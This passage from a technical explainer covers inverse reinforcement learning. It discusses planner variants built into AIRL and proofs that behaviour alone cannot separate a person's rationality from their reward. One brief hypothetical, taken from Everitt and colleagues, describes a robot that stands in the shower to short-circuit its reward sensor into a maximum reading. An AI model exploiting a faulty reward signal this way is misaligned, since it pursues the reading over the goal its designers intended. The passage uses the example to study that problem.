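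In the simulated experiments with D-REX and SSRR, the demonstrators did not share a wrong preference. Brown and colleagues took their demonstrations from agents partly trained on the true reward. These agents lacked skill but were learning to pursue the right goal. T-REX, the earlier method that D-REX uses to learn from its rankings, can take rankings from people instead. A person who ranks trips to Z above trips to X can correct the short-sighted experts' mistake, unless that person is short-sighted too.

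## Building a different planner into AIRL

Weighting demonstrations can't remove a bias that every demonstrator shares. If we know what kind of bias it is, we can instead build it into the planner in AIRL's model of the expert, so that AIRL doesn't have to fit the biased behavior through the reward.

AIRL relies on the maximum-causal-entropy model in three places. The discriminator compares f with log π(a|s), the policy maximises the discounted sum of all future rewards, and an entropy bonus determines the kind of randomness in the modelled expert's actions. Researchers have changed each of these, but not every change affects the learned reward.

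### The short-sighted expert with the right planner

In the X–Y–Z problem, the short-sighted expert's choices led AIRL to give the distant prize Z a reward of 0 instead of 3. Suppose the discriminator used the right planner. An expert who looks one step ahead compares only the rewards of the next states, so f would be

f(s,a,s′) = γg(s′) − b(s)

where b(s) makes the action probabilities add up to 1. The expert chose Y over X with log-odds of −0.9, so the fit now requires

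0.9g(Y) − 0.9g(X) = −0.9

The true rewards, 0 for Y and 1 for X, satisfy this equation. But g(Z) no longer appears in it, because the expert's choice contains no information about a prize the expert didn't consider. Using the right planner therefore avoids the wrong answer for Z but leaves its reward undetermined.

In the second layout, where Z is one step from the start, the expert's choices imply the missing equation, g(Z) − g(X) = 2. If we also know that X is worth 1, the two layouts give all three true rewards, and a far-sighted policy trained on those rewards goes to Z in both layouts. With the standard planner, the same demonstrations produced a reward that still sent the policy to X in the first layout.

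### Policies that look different distances ahead

People don't look the same distance ahead in every situation. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, introduce a version of AIRL for this case, called SC-AIRL (state-conditional AIRL). It gives each person one reward r(s,a) and several policies, each with its own planning depth h. A router, which is a small network, gives the probability p(h|s) of each depth in each state. The predicted behaviour is the mixture

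π_mix(a|s) = Σ_h p(h|s) π_h(a|s)

Each policy learns from an estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected. For depth h, the estimate at time t is

A_t = Σ_{k=0}^{h−1} (γλ)ᵏ δ_{t+k}, with δ_t = r(s_t,a_t) + γV_h(s_{t+1}) − V_h(s_t)

Here γ is 0.99, λ is 0.95, and V_h is a critic, a network that estimates the value of a state. Rewards more than h steps away affect the estimate only through the critic.

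SC-AIRL also removes AIRL's shaping term. Over h steps, the shaping terms add up to γʰΦ(s_{t+h}) − Φ(s_t), where Φ is a learned potential. The potential at the horizon, Φ(s_{t+h}), would give every policy an estimate of what lies beyond the horizon, so Kim and colleagues set Φ to zero and use f = r(s,a). Without the shaping term, they can't separate the reward from the dynamics as AIRL does, so they don't treat the learned reward as the person's true reward or transfer it to a changed environment.

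Training repeats the first four of these steps and ends with the fifth:

1. Run the policy for each depth and record its behaviour.
2. Train the discriminator, and with it the reward, using an equal mixture of the policies in its formula.
3. Score the recorded behaviour with the new reward.
4. Update each policy using its own depth.
5. Freeze the reward and the policies, and fit the router to the person's recorded actions by maximum likelihood.

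Training the router alongside the policies worked less well. In runs that trained and tested on all the data, it lowered the share of correctly predicted actions from 77% to 73%.

The policies also receive a hand-written reward at the end of each episode, such as −50 for a crash in the driving task. Every version of AIRL in the comparison uses the same hand-written reward, so no policy depends on an inferred reward alone.

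### Predicting pedestrians and drivers

Kim and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant in two computer tasks. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross roads with moving cars. In the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway and tried to overtake other cars. Both tasks had five actions. They tested the models on maps and traffic scenarios not used in training.

The table gives the share of actions that each model predicted correctly and its log loss, for which lower is better.

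| Model | Pedestrian accuracy | Pedestrian log loss | Highway accuracy | Highway log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 15.67 | 62.9% | 4.42 |
| One depth only | 61.0% | 2.11 | 65.4% | 2.68 |
| Depth weights fixed for each episode | 61.7% | 1.66 | 67.5% | 1.74 |
| SC-AIRL | 64.7% | 1.58 | 71.8% | 1.51 |
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 0.95 | 79.4% | 0.62 |

SC-AIRL was more accurate than every other method that learned a reward, but less accurate than behavioural cloning. On the highway, participants left the controls alone 79.4% of the time, so a program that always predicted this would also have been more accurate than SC-AIRL.

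The log losses are also high. Guessing evenly among five actions gives a log loss of 1.61. SC-AIRL does only slightly better than that, and standard AIRL does much worse, so it must have given almost no probability to many of the participants' actions. Its policies were trained with an entropy weight of 0.01 instead of the 1 required by the maximum-causal-entropy model, which may have made them too deterministic. This baseline is therefore a poor test of how well a soft-optimal expert describes people.

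Part of SC-AIRL's advantage comes from averaging several overconfident policies. In one highway run, the log loss was 2.69 for a single depth, 1.53 for an equal mixture of the four depths and 1.44 with the router. The router did more for accuracy, raising it from 68.8% with equal weights to 72.0%. Removing the shaping term from standard AIRL did not significantly change log loss in either task.

SC-AIRL also behaved more like the participants when it controlled the pedestrian. Standard AIRL waited 15.5 percentage points less often than the participants, and SC-AIRL reduced this gap to 4.9 points.

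### Whether SC-AIRL finds a better reward

None of these results measures the accuracy of the learned reward, because nobody knows the participants' true preferences. The game's score is a poor substitute, since people may care about other things.

SC-AIRL's formula gives little reason to expect a better reward. As in standard AIRL, the learner's action probabilities cancel in the best discriminator, which leaves

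r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(d_E(s)/d_mix(s))

SC-AIRL runs each policy separately, so the cancellation is exact only if all the policies visit the same states equally often. The planning depth changes how the policies respond to the reward, but the differences in reward between actions still come from log π_E. A short-sighted pedestrian's bias would therefore remain in the reward. Correcting it requires changing f, as in the X–Y–Z calculation.

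The experiments are consistent with this. SC-AIRL's rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 with standard AIRL's in the pedestrian task and 0.86 on the highway. Rewards from two runs of SC-AIRL with different random seeds correlated only slightly more strongly, at about 0.80 and 0.87.

In practice, neither method's reward matched log π_E closely. Kim and colleagues divided the pedestrian task into ten situations by road position and distance to the nearest car. Both rewards favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten, but participants waited more often than they moved forward in six. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward is distinct from the policy. But the best discriminator would have reproduced the participants' preferences, so the mismatch may also mean that the discriminator was poorly fitted.

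It is also unclear whether the inferred depths measure foresight. Kim and colleagues show that if the critic is exact, the expected estimate A_t is the same at every depth. In the X–Y–Z problem, an exact critic would account for the valuable prize that Y leads to, so even a policy with a depth of 1 would head for Z. Policies with different depths differ only because their critics are imperfect. The depth controls how much a policy relies on observed rewards rather than on its critic, which is not the same as how far ahead a person looks.

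Kim and colleagues compared the inferred depths with questionnaire answers to see whether the depths reflect anything about the participants. In the pedestrian task, more anxious participants had inferred depths that varied less, with a correlation of −0.30 (p = 0.033). The correlation weakened to −0.23 (p = 0.108) after controlling for the task score. It also depended on how long the router trained. It was −0.13 after 250 steps and −0.30 after 500, the length used for the main result, although the router's predictions on new maps were slightly worse after 500 steps.

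Kim and colleagues then simulated participants whose mix of depths was the same in every state, and fitted a new router to their behaviour. The correlation with anxiety was still −0.24. This correlation can therefore arise from differences in people's average mix of depths, even if nobody changes depth with the state.

The second measure was how much the inferred depth changed near a car. After controlling for the task score, its correlation with impulsivity was +0.42 on the highway (p = 0.003) and −0.25 in the pedestrian task (p = 0.080). The signs differ because the average depth rose near a car for drivers and fell for pedestrians. In both tasks, more impulsive people tended to show a larger change.

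However, participants' rankings on the highway measure correlated at only about 0.2 between training runs, so Kim and colleagues averaged three runs. They also acknowledge that people whose choices only become noisier near a car could appear to change how far ahead they plan. They suggest testing the measure by putting people under time pressure, which should shorten their planning.

### A horizon for route choice

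Planning depth has a different meaning in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023), a study of 110 million trips. Its method, RHIP, adjusts the reward until a modelled driver uses the same roads as the recorded drivers. RHIP uses the modelled driver's predictions directly in each update instead of training a classifier, so changing the planner changes the reward.

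RHIP first computes the value of the best route from every point to the destination, then applies the maximum-entropy equations for H steps back from those values. The modelled driver chooses at random for H steps and follows the best route after that. This model is the Boltzmann-rational expert when H = 1 and the maximum-entropy expert when H is unlimited. At the junction with the ten-exit roundabout, without discounting, the modelled driver takes B 38% of the time at H = 1 and 86% at H = 2, because the ten exits count as a bonus only at H = 2.

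In tests on nine cities and their surroundings, RHIP with H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the standard maximum-entropy method. The gain in accuracy was small. With the most detailed reward model, RHIP predicted the exact driving route 50.3% of the time, compared with 50.1% for maximum entropy and 49.9% for the Boltzmann-rational model. Barnes and colleagues call the improvement statistically significant, but they used a threshold of p < 0.122. The reward model mattered much more, since RHIP with a simple linear reward predicted the exact route only 45.5% of the time.

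Barnes and colleagues hypothesize that people may consider many routes over a short distance and approximate the rest. In RHIP, the driver always knows the best way to the destination, so the horizon doesn't make the driver short-sighted. Barnes and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by MacGlashan and Littman, whose planner assumes zero reward beyond the horizon. With a horizon of one step, MacGlashan and Littman's planner is the short-sighted expert of the X–Y–Z problem.

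The study also includes an example of a reward that improved predictions without describing a preference. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. A model with a separate reward for every road segment learned a higher reward there, which corrected the route by compensating for the error in the map.

### Replacing Shannon entropy

The entropy bonus determines how AIRL converts the frequency of mistakes into the strength of a preference. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow other measures of randomness in place of the usual one, known as Shannon entropy. Let Ω(π) be a convex penalty that the expert pays for being predictable. Shannon entropy corresponds to Ω = Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s). Their version of AIRL, called RAIRL, replaces log π in the discriminator's log-odds with

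t(s,a;π) = Ω′(a) − Σ_b π(b|s) Ω′(b) + Ω(π)

where Ω′(a) is the rate at which the penalty rises with the probability of action a. When the learner matches the expert, the learned reward equals t(s,a;π_E). For Shannon entropy this is log π_E, as in AIRL. Unlike SC-AIRL, RAIRL changes the formula that produces the reward.

An alternative is Tsallis entropy, a family of measures that includes Shannon entropy as a limiting case. One member is 1 − Σ_a π(a|s)², which gives

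t(s,a;π) = 2π(a|s) − Σ_b π(b|s)² − 1

An expert who maximises reward plus this entropy gives zero probability to actions that are bad enough, while a soft-optimal expert gives every action some probability. For a single choice between A and B, the table shows how much better A must be to explain how often an expert chooses it.

| Expert chooses A | Difference under Shannon entropy | Difference under Tsallis entropy |
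|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.60 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.96 |
| 100% | infinite | 2 or more |

The two models yield similar rewards for an expert who makes many mistakes, but different rewards for a careful one. Suppose an engineer takes the reward learned from the expert who chooses action A 99% of the time and adds a penalty of 3 to A. A policy trained on the result still takes A under Shannon entropy but switches to B under Tsallis entropy. Before the penalty is added, both rewards reproduce the expert's choices exactly, so the engineer can't tell from the demonstrations which one to use.

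Jeon and colleagues first tested RAIRL on a single choice between four actions. RAIRL recovered the expected rewards when the expert used all four. When the expert never took two of them, an ordinary reward network learned the wrong rewards for those two, but a network that computed its reward from a set of action probabilities learned the right ones. The "true" rewards in this test were computed from t(s,a;π_E), so the test could show whether training reached the intended formula, but not whether the chosen entropy describes a real demonstrator.

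On simulated robots, RAIRL matched the expert's score on three of four tasks. But when Jeon and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on the learned rewards, those policies did not closely match the expert's behaviour. They think this is because the probability densities of continuous actions have no upper limit, which makes training noisy.

The expert in RAIRL's model still plans over the whole future and has correct beliefs about the environment. Changing the entropy can therefore correct the assumed pattern of mistakes, but it doesn't account for short-sightedness or false beliefs.

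### Risk aversion in the expert and in the learner

Adding risk aversion to imitation learning can mean either modeling the expert as risk-averse, in order to infer what they want, or making the learner cautious whether or not the expert is.

Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) do the latter in *RAIL*. They found that on several simulated robots, GAIL's policies had failures with very high cost more often than the experts did, even though GAIL does well on average. Their method adds a multiple of the conditional value at risk to GAIL's objective. At the level they used, this is the average cost of the worst 10% of trajectories. If 90 trajectories out of 100 cost 1 and ten cost 20, the average cost is 2.9 but the conditional value at risk is 20. If all 100 cost 3, the average is slightly higher, but the conditional value at risk falls to 3.

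The true cost is unknown during training, so RAIL takes its costs from the discriminator. It therefore penalizes most heavily the trajectories that look least like the expert's. Santara and colleagues report that the resulting policies had fewer extreme failures than GAIL's. RAIL applies the same penalty whatever the expert's attitude to risk, so it can't be used to infer that attitude.

Modeling the expert's own attitude to risk requires building it into the planner. Santara and colleagues describe work by Majumdar and colleagues that estimates the expert's risk envelope, a set of probabilities for each outcome. The expert judges a gamble as if the worst probabilities in the set were true. Suppose a person prefers a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, but prefers the gamble to a sure 4. They then treat the chance of winning as somewhere between 4/11 (36%) and 5/11 (45%). Majumdar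 and colleagues choose a conservative estimate, which here would be 36%. The prize keeps its full value of 11, and the planner accounts for the person's caution. Standard AIRL explained a risk-averse expert's choices by lowering the value of the prize.

The learned reward would change only if f gave the choice probabilities of an expert who judges gambles using a risk envelope. If the envelope were used only to train AIRL's policy, the discriminator would still produce log π_E, and the expert's caution would still lower the learned value of the prize.

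## Why behaviour cannot reveal both rationality and reward

Changing the planner improves the learned reward only if we know how the demonstrator departs from the standard model. Without further assumptions, we cannot learn this from the demonstrations by fitting the planner and the reward together, even with unlimited data.

### One choice, several explanations

Suppose someone chooses option A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. The log-odds are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. In both noisy models, the log-odds for a single choice equal the difference in reward divided by the temperature, so the reward difference we infer depends on the temperature we assume.

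| Assumed person | Temperature | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses noisily but favours the better option | 1 | 1.39 |
| Does the same with less noise | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Seeks the worse option | −1 | −1.39 |
| Chooses from habit, whatever the rewards | none | any number |

A negative temperature makes worse options more likely than better ones. Few people behave this way in general, but someone who has confused two labels or road signs does so for a while. Assuming the wrong temperature rescales the learned reward, and if the assumed temperature is positive but the true one is negative, the rescaling reverses every preference.

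More observations would only give a more precise estimate of the 80%. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this point. It considers two possible worlds that produce exactly the same records but have different best actions. Here, A is better in one world and B in the other. A procedure that picks A with probability q after reading the records does so in both worlds, so it is right with probability q in one and at most 1 − q in the other. In at least one world, it is therefore wrong at least half the time. Extra records of the same kind do not change this.

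### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, extend the problem from one choice to a whole policy. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows the environment and the person's policy π exactly, and so can already predict everything the person will do. A candidate reward R gives each state-action pair a number between −1 and 1. The policies are deterministic, although the setting can imitate random ones.

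A planner p can be any function from rewards to policies. A planner–reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π. The observer has to choose among the compatible pairs.

Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The planner that returns π whatever reward it receives proves this. The theorem's second part, that any planner able to produce π does so for at least one reward, is true by definition. Knowing the policy therefore rules out no rewards, and rules out only the planners that never produce that policy.

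Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. The result depends on not knowing the planner. If we know that the expert is soft-optimal, and we also know the dynamics and the discount, then behaviour determines the reward up to shaping, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out. If the planner could be anything, a traveller who always takes A could have any allowed reward for A, including the lowest.

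Bayesian inference does not avoid the problem. The probability of the policy given a reward is

P(π|R) = Σ_p P(π|R,p) P(p)

and an observer cannot compute this without P(p), a prior probability for each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the situation to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

### The cost of a wrong guess

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a limit on how well any policy can do across all the candidate rewards when an observer cannot identify the true one.

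The proof compares a reward R with its negative. Let M and m be the highest and lowest expected returns that any policy can get under R, and let V be the return of the policy we choose. Our regret under R is M − V. Under −R, the best possible return is −m and ours is −V, so our regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever we choose, so one of them is at least half of M − m. Taking the reward with the widest range of returns gives

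max_R Reg(π,R) ≥ ½ max_{π′,R} Reg(π′,R)

No policy can therefore guarantee a regret below half the worst possible. In the 80/20 example, the two actions differ in reward by 1.39, but either could be the better one. Always taking A loses nothing if A is better and 1.39 if it is worse. Tossing a coin loses 0.69 on average in both cases, which is half the worst case.

Everitt and colleagues proved the theorem for a robot that receives a faulty reward signal. In their example, standing in the shower short-circuits the robot's sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. The robot does badly by staying in the shower if that reading is false, and by baking cakes instead if the reading for cakes is the false one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same reasoning to a person's policy, which they treat as a corrupted version of the best policy.

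The bound describes the worst case but not how likely it is. Most of us would consider a completely reversed preference very unlikely, but that judgement comes from what we already believe about people.

One referee for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) saw little novelty in this part of the paper because Everitt and colleagues had already proved the theorem. The referee considered the result on simplicity the main contribution.

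### Preferring the simplest explanation

When many explanations fit the data, a common remedy is to prefer the simplest (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner–reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. They describe three pairs that fit any policy π but are useless as accounts of what the person wants.

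| Planner | Reward | What an optimiser of this reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π for every reward | Zero everywhere | Anything, since all policies are equally good |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Copies the person |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Never does what the person would do |

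Under the indifferent pair, the traveller who always takes A has no preferences, and under the greedy pair, the traveller loves taking A for its own sake. Under the anti-greedy pair, the traveller hates taking A and always picks the option they hate most.

By Proposition 7, these degenerate pairs are among the simplest pairs compatible with π. Let K be the complexity of the simplest compatible pair. We can extend that pair's program with a few instructions that apply the planner to the reward, which gives π, and then build a degenerate pair from π. The greedy planner only has to loop over actions and keep the best one, and its reward only has to check whether an action is the one π takes. If the additions never take more than c bits, each degenerate pair has a complexity of at most K + c. Its complexity is also at least K, because it is compatible with π.

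Proposition 8 concerns a reversed version of the right answer. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of a reward before using it, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

If (p, R) is compatible with the policy, so is (−p, −R). A few sign changes turn either pair into the other, so their complexities differ by at most c. A sensible account of someone's wishes is therefore about as simple as an account in which the person has the opposite wishes and always plans to get the opposite of what they want.

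Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity:

- **Running time.** The indifferent pair takes no longer to run than π itself. The greedy planner has to consult π once for each action, but if it can read the reward's program, it can recognise π inside and run it once.
- **A limit on one part.** The zero reward is as simple as a reward can be, and the greedy planner is nearly as simple as a planner can be. Limiting the complexity of just the reward or just the planner therefore leaves a degenerate pair available.
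- **Equal complexity for both parts.** This excludes all three pairs in the table, but a mixture can use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives an informal version of the argument. In a note there, the editor compares the argument to a claim that regularisation, machine learning's usual penalty on complicated models, would not solve the problem, but adds that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and only suggests this wider conclusion.

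### What the proofs leave open

Both propositions assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which the extra instructions are short. In a language designed to express the sensible pair as the single character 0, that pair would be far simpler than its rivals. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and Armstrong and Mindermann leave the size of c to intuition.

The size of the difference in length matters because the usual simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for every additional bit. If the sensible pair were the simplest way to generate someone's behaviour, the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, since their programs would have to contain the sensible pair. Proposition 7 does not rule out a difference of 20 bits, which would favour the sensible pair by about a million to one.

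Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further conjecture, that the reasonable pair is not close to the minimum complexity. By "reasonable", they mean that it agrees with human judgements about rationality. They say that a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the whole problem, so their arguments for the conjecture are mostly qualitative.

For the conjecture to be true, the reasonable pair must contain a lot of information beyond what is in the policy. One argument that it does is that human biases are full of detail. In a study of anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner must include such details, but so must anything that predicts the person's behaviour exactly, including the degenerate pairs.

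They argue for this on the grounds that people disagree about what is rational. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational response to the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If several decompositions of the same policy are reasonable, picking one takes information that is not in the policy. This supports the conjecture, but the amount of information could be small, since picking one item from a list of a thousand takes only ten bits.

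Their last argument is that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure that goes from behaviour to preferences. This failure is better evidence that the problem is hard in practice than that the answer is complex, because a procedure can be short and still impossible to use. For example, "Search for the shortest program that produces this policy" takes one line to write, but no computer could carry it out for a human's policy.

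An earlier draft of the paper used the claim about complexity as a formal assumption in a theorem. The referee who questioned the novelty of the regret bound also called this assumption strong and unjustified, but found the explanation in the response to the reviews convincing. Another NIPS referee thought the paper made strong claims with few facts to support them.

Proposition 8 does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, its reversed version would be only a few bits more complex. A strict simplicity prior might still favour the sensible pair, but only because the language happens to express it with fewer minus signs, and the number of minus signs is hardly evidence about what someone wants.

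### Why more environments do not help

If the expert is optimal, observing it in new environments can remove much of the ambiguity about its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Amin and Singh on an observer who watches an optimal agent under every possible set of dynamics. This observer can learn the reward up to an added constant and a positive scale factor, neither of which affects which behaviour is best.

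Observing the person in more environments doesn't help when the planner is unrestricted. We can include the environment's name in the state, so that the person's policies in all the environments become one policy in a larger environment. Theorem 1 then applies to that policy. In the X–Y–Z problem, the short-sighted expert's behaviour in enough new layouts contradicted AIRL's account of it, but only because AIRL's planner was fixed. With a free planner, behaviour in a new layout can rule out a particular pair of planner and reward, but some other planner will always produce the new behaviour from the same reward.

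Observing the person in new environments can't separate a pair from its reversed version either, because −p(−R) always equals p(R) and so the two make the same predictions everywhere. A model can therefore predict behaviour correctly in every test and still be wrong about whether each outcome is good or bad for the person.

Economists use models of this kind to judge whether a policy benefits people. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated a model of Danish car owners, who faced one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Gillingham and colleagues used the inferred preferences to calculate the effects of tax rates that Denmark had never tried, and found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would benefit most citizens. If we reverse both the planner and the reward, the model predicts the same purchases at every tax rate, but each benefit becomes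 a loss. Economists exclude the reversed version by assuming that buyers pursue their own interests.

Not knowing an agent's beliefs limits what we can infer from its behaviour, even when the agent is optimal and we know its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI knows exactly how well each treatment works on its present patients. An observer wants to predict which treatment it would choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Outcomes are between 0 and 1, so before the observer sees any data, the advantage the AI expects from the second treatment could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The data narrow this range to between −0.4 and 0.8, so the AI might still choose either treatment. The paper also shows that in other cases the data can rule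 out some actions.

### AIRL's reward as a degenerate pair

With an unrestricted reward, AIRL ends with f = log π_E. Suppose we give this reward to a planner that looks only at immediate rewards and chooses each action with probability equal to the exponential of its reward. Since exp(log π_E) = π_E, the planner reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly. This planner and reward are a noisy version of Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, where the planner also looks only at immediate rewards and the reward is also highest for whatever the expert usually did.

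AIRL assumes a far-sighted soft-optimal planner instead, but the two planners behave identically on this reward because the soft value of every state is zero.

log π_E is still useful as a reward if the expert is soft-optimal, because it then has the same optimal policies as the true reward, as long as the dynamics stay the same. Without assuming soft-optimality, we can only treat log π_E as a record of what the expert did.

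An optimiser of the greedy pair's reward copies the person, but an optimiser of log π_E may not. For example, at the junction with the ten-exit roundabout, the soft-optimal traveller usually took B, but an optimiser of the traveller's log π_E always takes A.

AIRL's state-only version excludes log π_E, but it does so by restricting the reward instead of the planner, and demonstrations can't confirm that restriction.

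### Restricting the planner

Theorem 1 allows every possible planner, but IRL methods always restrict the planner in some way, and many of them work.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on the restriction. It studies someone who is still learning what they like, such as a film viewer trying different genres. The observer sees which films the viewer chooses but not how much the viewer enjoys them.

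The first assumption is only that the viewer's average regret per choice shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then simply assign all the reward to whatever the viewer chose last. Over the whole period, someone who followed these predictions would lose at most 1 more than the limit on the viewer's total regret. The predicted reward is close to the greedy pair's, but it is useful here because the assumption guarantees that the viewer's choices will become nearly optimal on average.

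Under this assumption, the observer still cannot learn how much better one genre is than another. Whatever method the observer uses, the average error in the estimated rewards never shrinks for some viewers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a guarantee for the sizes of the rewards by assuming that the viewer becomes Boltzmann-rational. For a single repeated choice, the observer must also know the temperature and the sum of the rewards. A viewer who consistently seeks the worse option satisfies neither assumption.

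In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader argued that a few obvious constraints would be enough. The reader had used a kitchen knife that morning to make a sandwich rather than for self-harm, and took this as enough evidence to reject a reversed reward. Armstrong replied that any particular reward is easy to reject, but that a great many wrong rewards are simpler than the right one. Excluding them all would amount to writing the right reward by hand.

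The sandwich is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the reversed pair predicts everything the sensible pair does. We reject the reversed pair because we already believe that people don't want to stab themselves.

Another reader proposed two general tests: the person's behaviour should score much better than random behaviour under the reward, and the planner should be quick to compute. The tests exclude the indifferent and anti-greedy pairs, but the greedy pair passes both, because the person's behaviour is perfect under its reward and its planner is very fast. An objection to the first test, raised in a further comment, is that if people's actions were making the future worse than random actions would, a program that relied on the test would conclude that they wanted the worse future.

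Paul Christiano's essay on the "easy goal inference problem" gives a reason why restricted planners succeed in some areas and not in others. The problem is to find any reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what they would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considers it wide open. In narrow areas such as driving from one place to another, people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. He expects such models to fail for tasks like designing a city or running a company.

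Christiano also explains why better prediction won't supply the missing model of human error, which he calls "the main affair". A perfectly accurate model of human behaviour lets a machine imitate people but not improve on them. To do better, the machine needs to know which actions are mistakes. Predictive accuracy can't settle this, because the behaviour is the same whether we call an action a mistake or a preference.

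### Evolution and limited computation

Some proposals try to derive the planner from how human minds came about. Resource-rational models treat many biases as the best use of limited time and computation. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such models could in theory provide a prior over planners, with many biases counting as optimal in our ancestors' environments, but they think this would be extremely difficult in practice. The approach also assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they reject. Christiano similarly argues that the most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which is not what we want to know.

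A comment on Armstrong's summary of this work, *reward learning summary*, suggests a prior that does not depend on evolution's goals. It scores each planner by the average reward it would earn on a randomly drawn reward function, with simple functions more likely to be drawn. Planners with higher scores get a higher prior probability, because minds that are good at getting what they want are more likely to exist.

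This prior would penalise the indifferent planner, which does no better than chance on average, and the anti-greedy planner, which does worse. But it would score the fully rational planner highest, and that planner can explain any policy. If its reward is 1 for doing what the person did and 0 for anything else, it will copy the person, because no other policy earns more, and every bias will count as a preference. To avoid this, we would also have to penalise strange rewards and decide how strange a reward we would accept before concluding that someone is irrational.

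Even a good theory of limited attention might not fill the gap. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who compare two options after gathering limited information. Someone who gives the choice almost no attention may answer nearly at random, and these answers carry almost no information about what the person would prefer after careful thought. Different explanations can fit such answers equally well. The paper proves that no method of analysing the same answers can avoid these limits, because they come from the answers themselves.

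### How people read one another

People work out each other's aims all the time and often agree, even though Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people who agree must therefore share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. These assumptions, which they call normative, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. They hope that a small set of them would let an algorithm learn the rest from data.

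Agreement shows that people share some of these assumptions, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true. For a machine meant to serve people, agreeing with common human judgement might be good enough, but agreement among people has limits. In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader pointed out that relationships and markets depend on people reading each other's intentions successfully. Another answered that this works mostly because people deal with others similar to them.

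Looking inside the decision-maker can help distinguish motives that produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and loses only if her opponent Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two motives have exactly opposite rewards but lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his behaviour. Even then, we would have to assume that its variables mean what their names suggest.

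Sometimes even a complete description of an agent's algorithm is not enough to determine its reward. In Armstrong's post, an agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then it presses a second button instead. The agent may like the first button, in which case the switch overrides its wishes. It may like the second, in which case the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch may change what it likes. The algorithm contains only the rule for pressing buttons, so we can't tell from it which description is right. One commenter suggested checking whether the switch harms the agent's evolutionary fitness, but this assumes that fitness is the right standard.

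The same difficulty arises on a larger scale with the human brain. In a comment on a later post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that a perfect model of the brain would not help unless we also had a function that turned a snapshot of the brain into beliefs, preferences and biases.

People also have opinions about their own values and mistakes, and *reward learning summary* proposes using these opinions as a source of normative assumptions. Even then, it expects human values to remain underdefined, changeable and open to manipulation, so settling them would be closer to defining them than to discovering them.

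## Choosing the extra assumptions

Demonstrations alone can't separate a person's planner from their reward, so learning the reward requires information from outside the demonstrations. Some methods use other tasks to learn about the planner, and some fix part of the reward in advance. Others keep a set of possible rewards and search for a policy that does reasonably well under all of them.

### Tasks with known rewards

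Suppose the person who chooses A over B 80% of the time also chooses between C and D, and we know that C is worth 1 more than D. If they choose C 73% of the time, their temperature is 1, and A is worth 1.39 more than B. If they choose C 94% of the time, their temperature is 0.36, and A is worth only 0.50 more than B. If they choose C 27% of the time, they seek out the worse option, so B is better than A. Choices in a task with known rewards can therefore rule out the reversed planner and reward.

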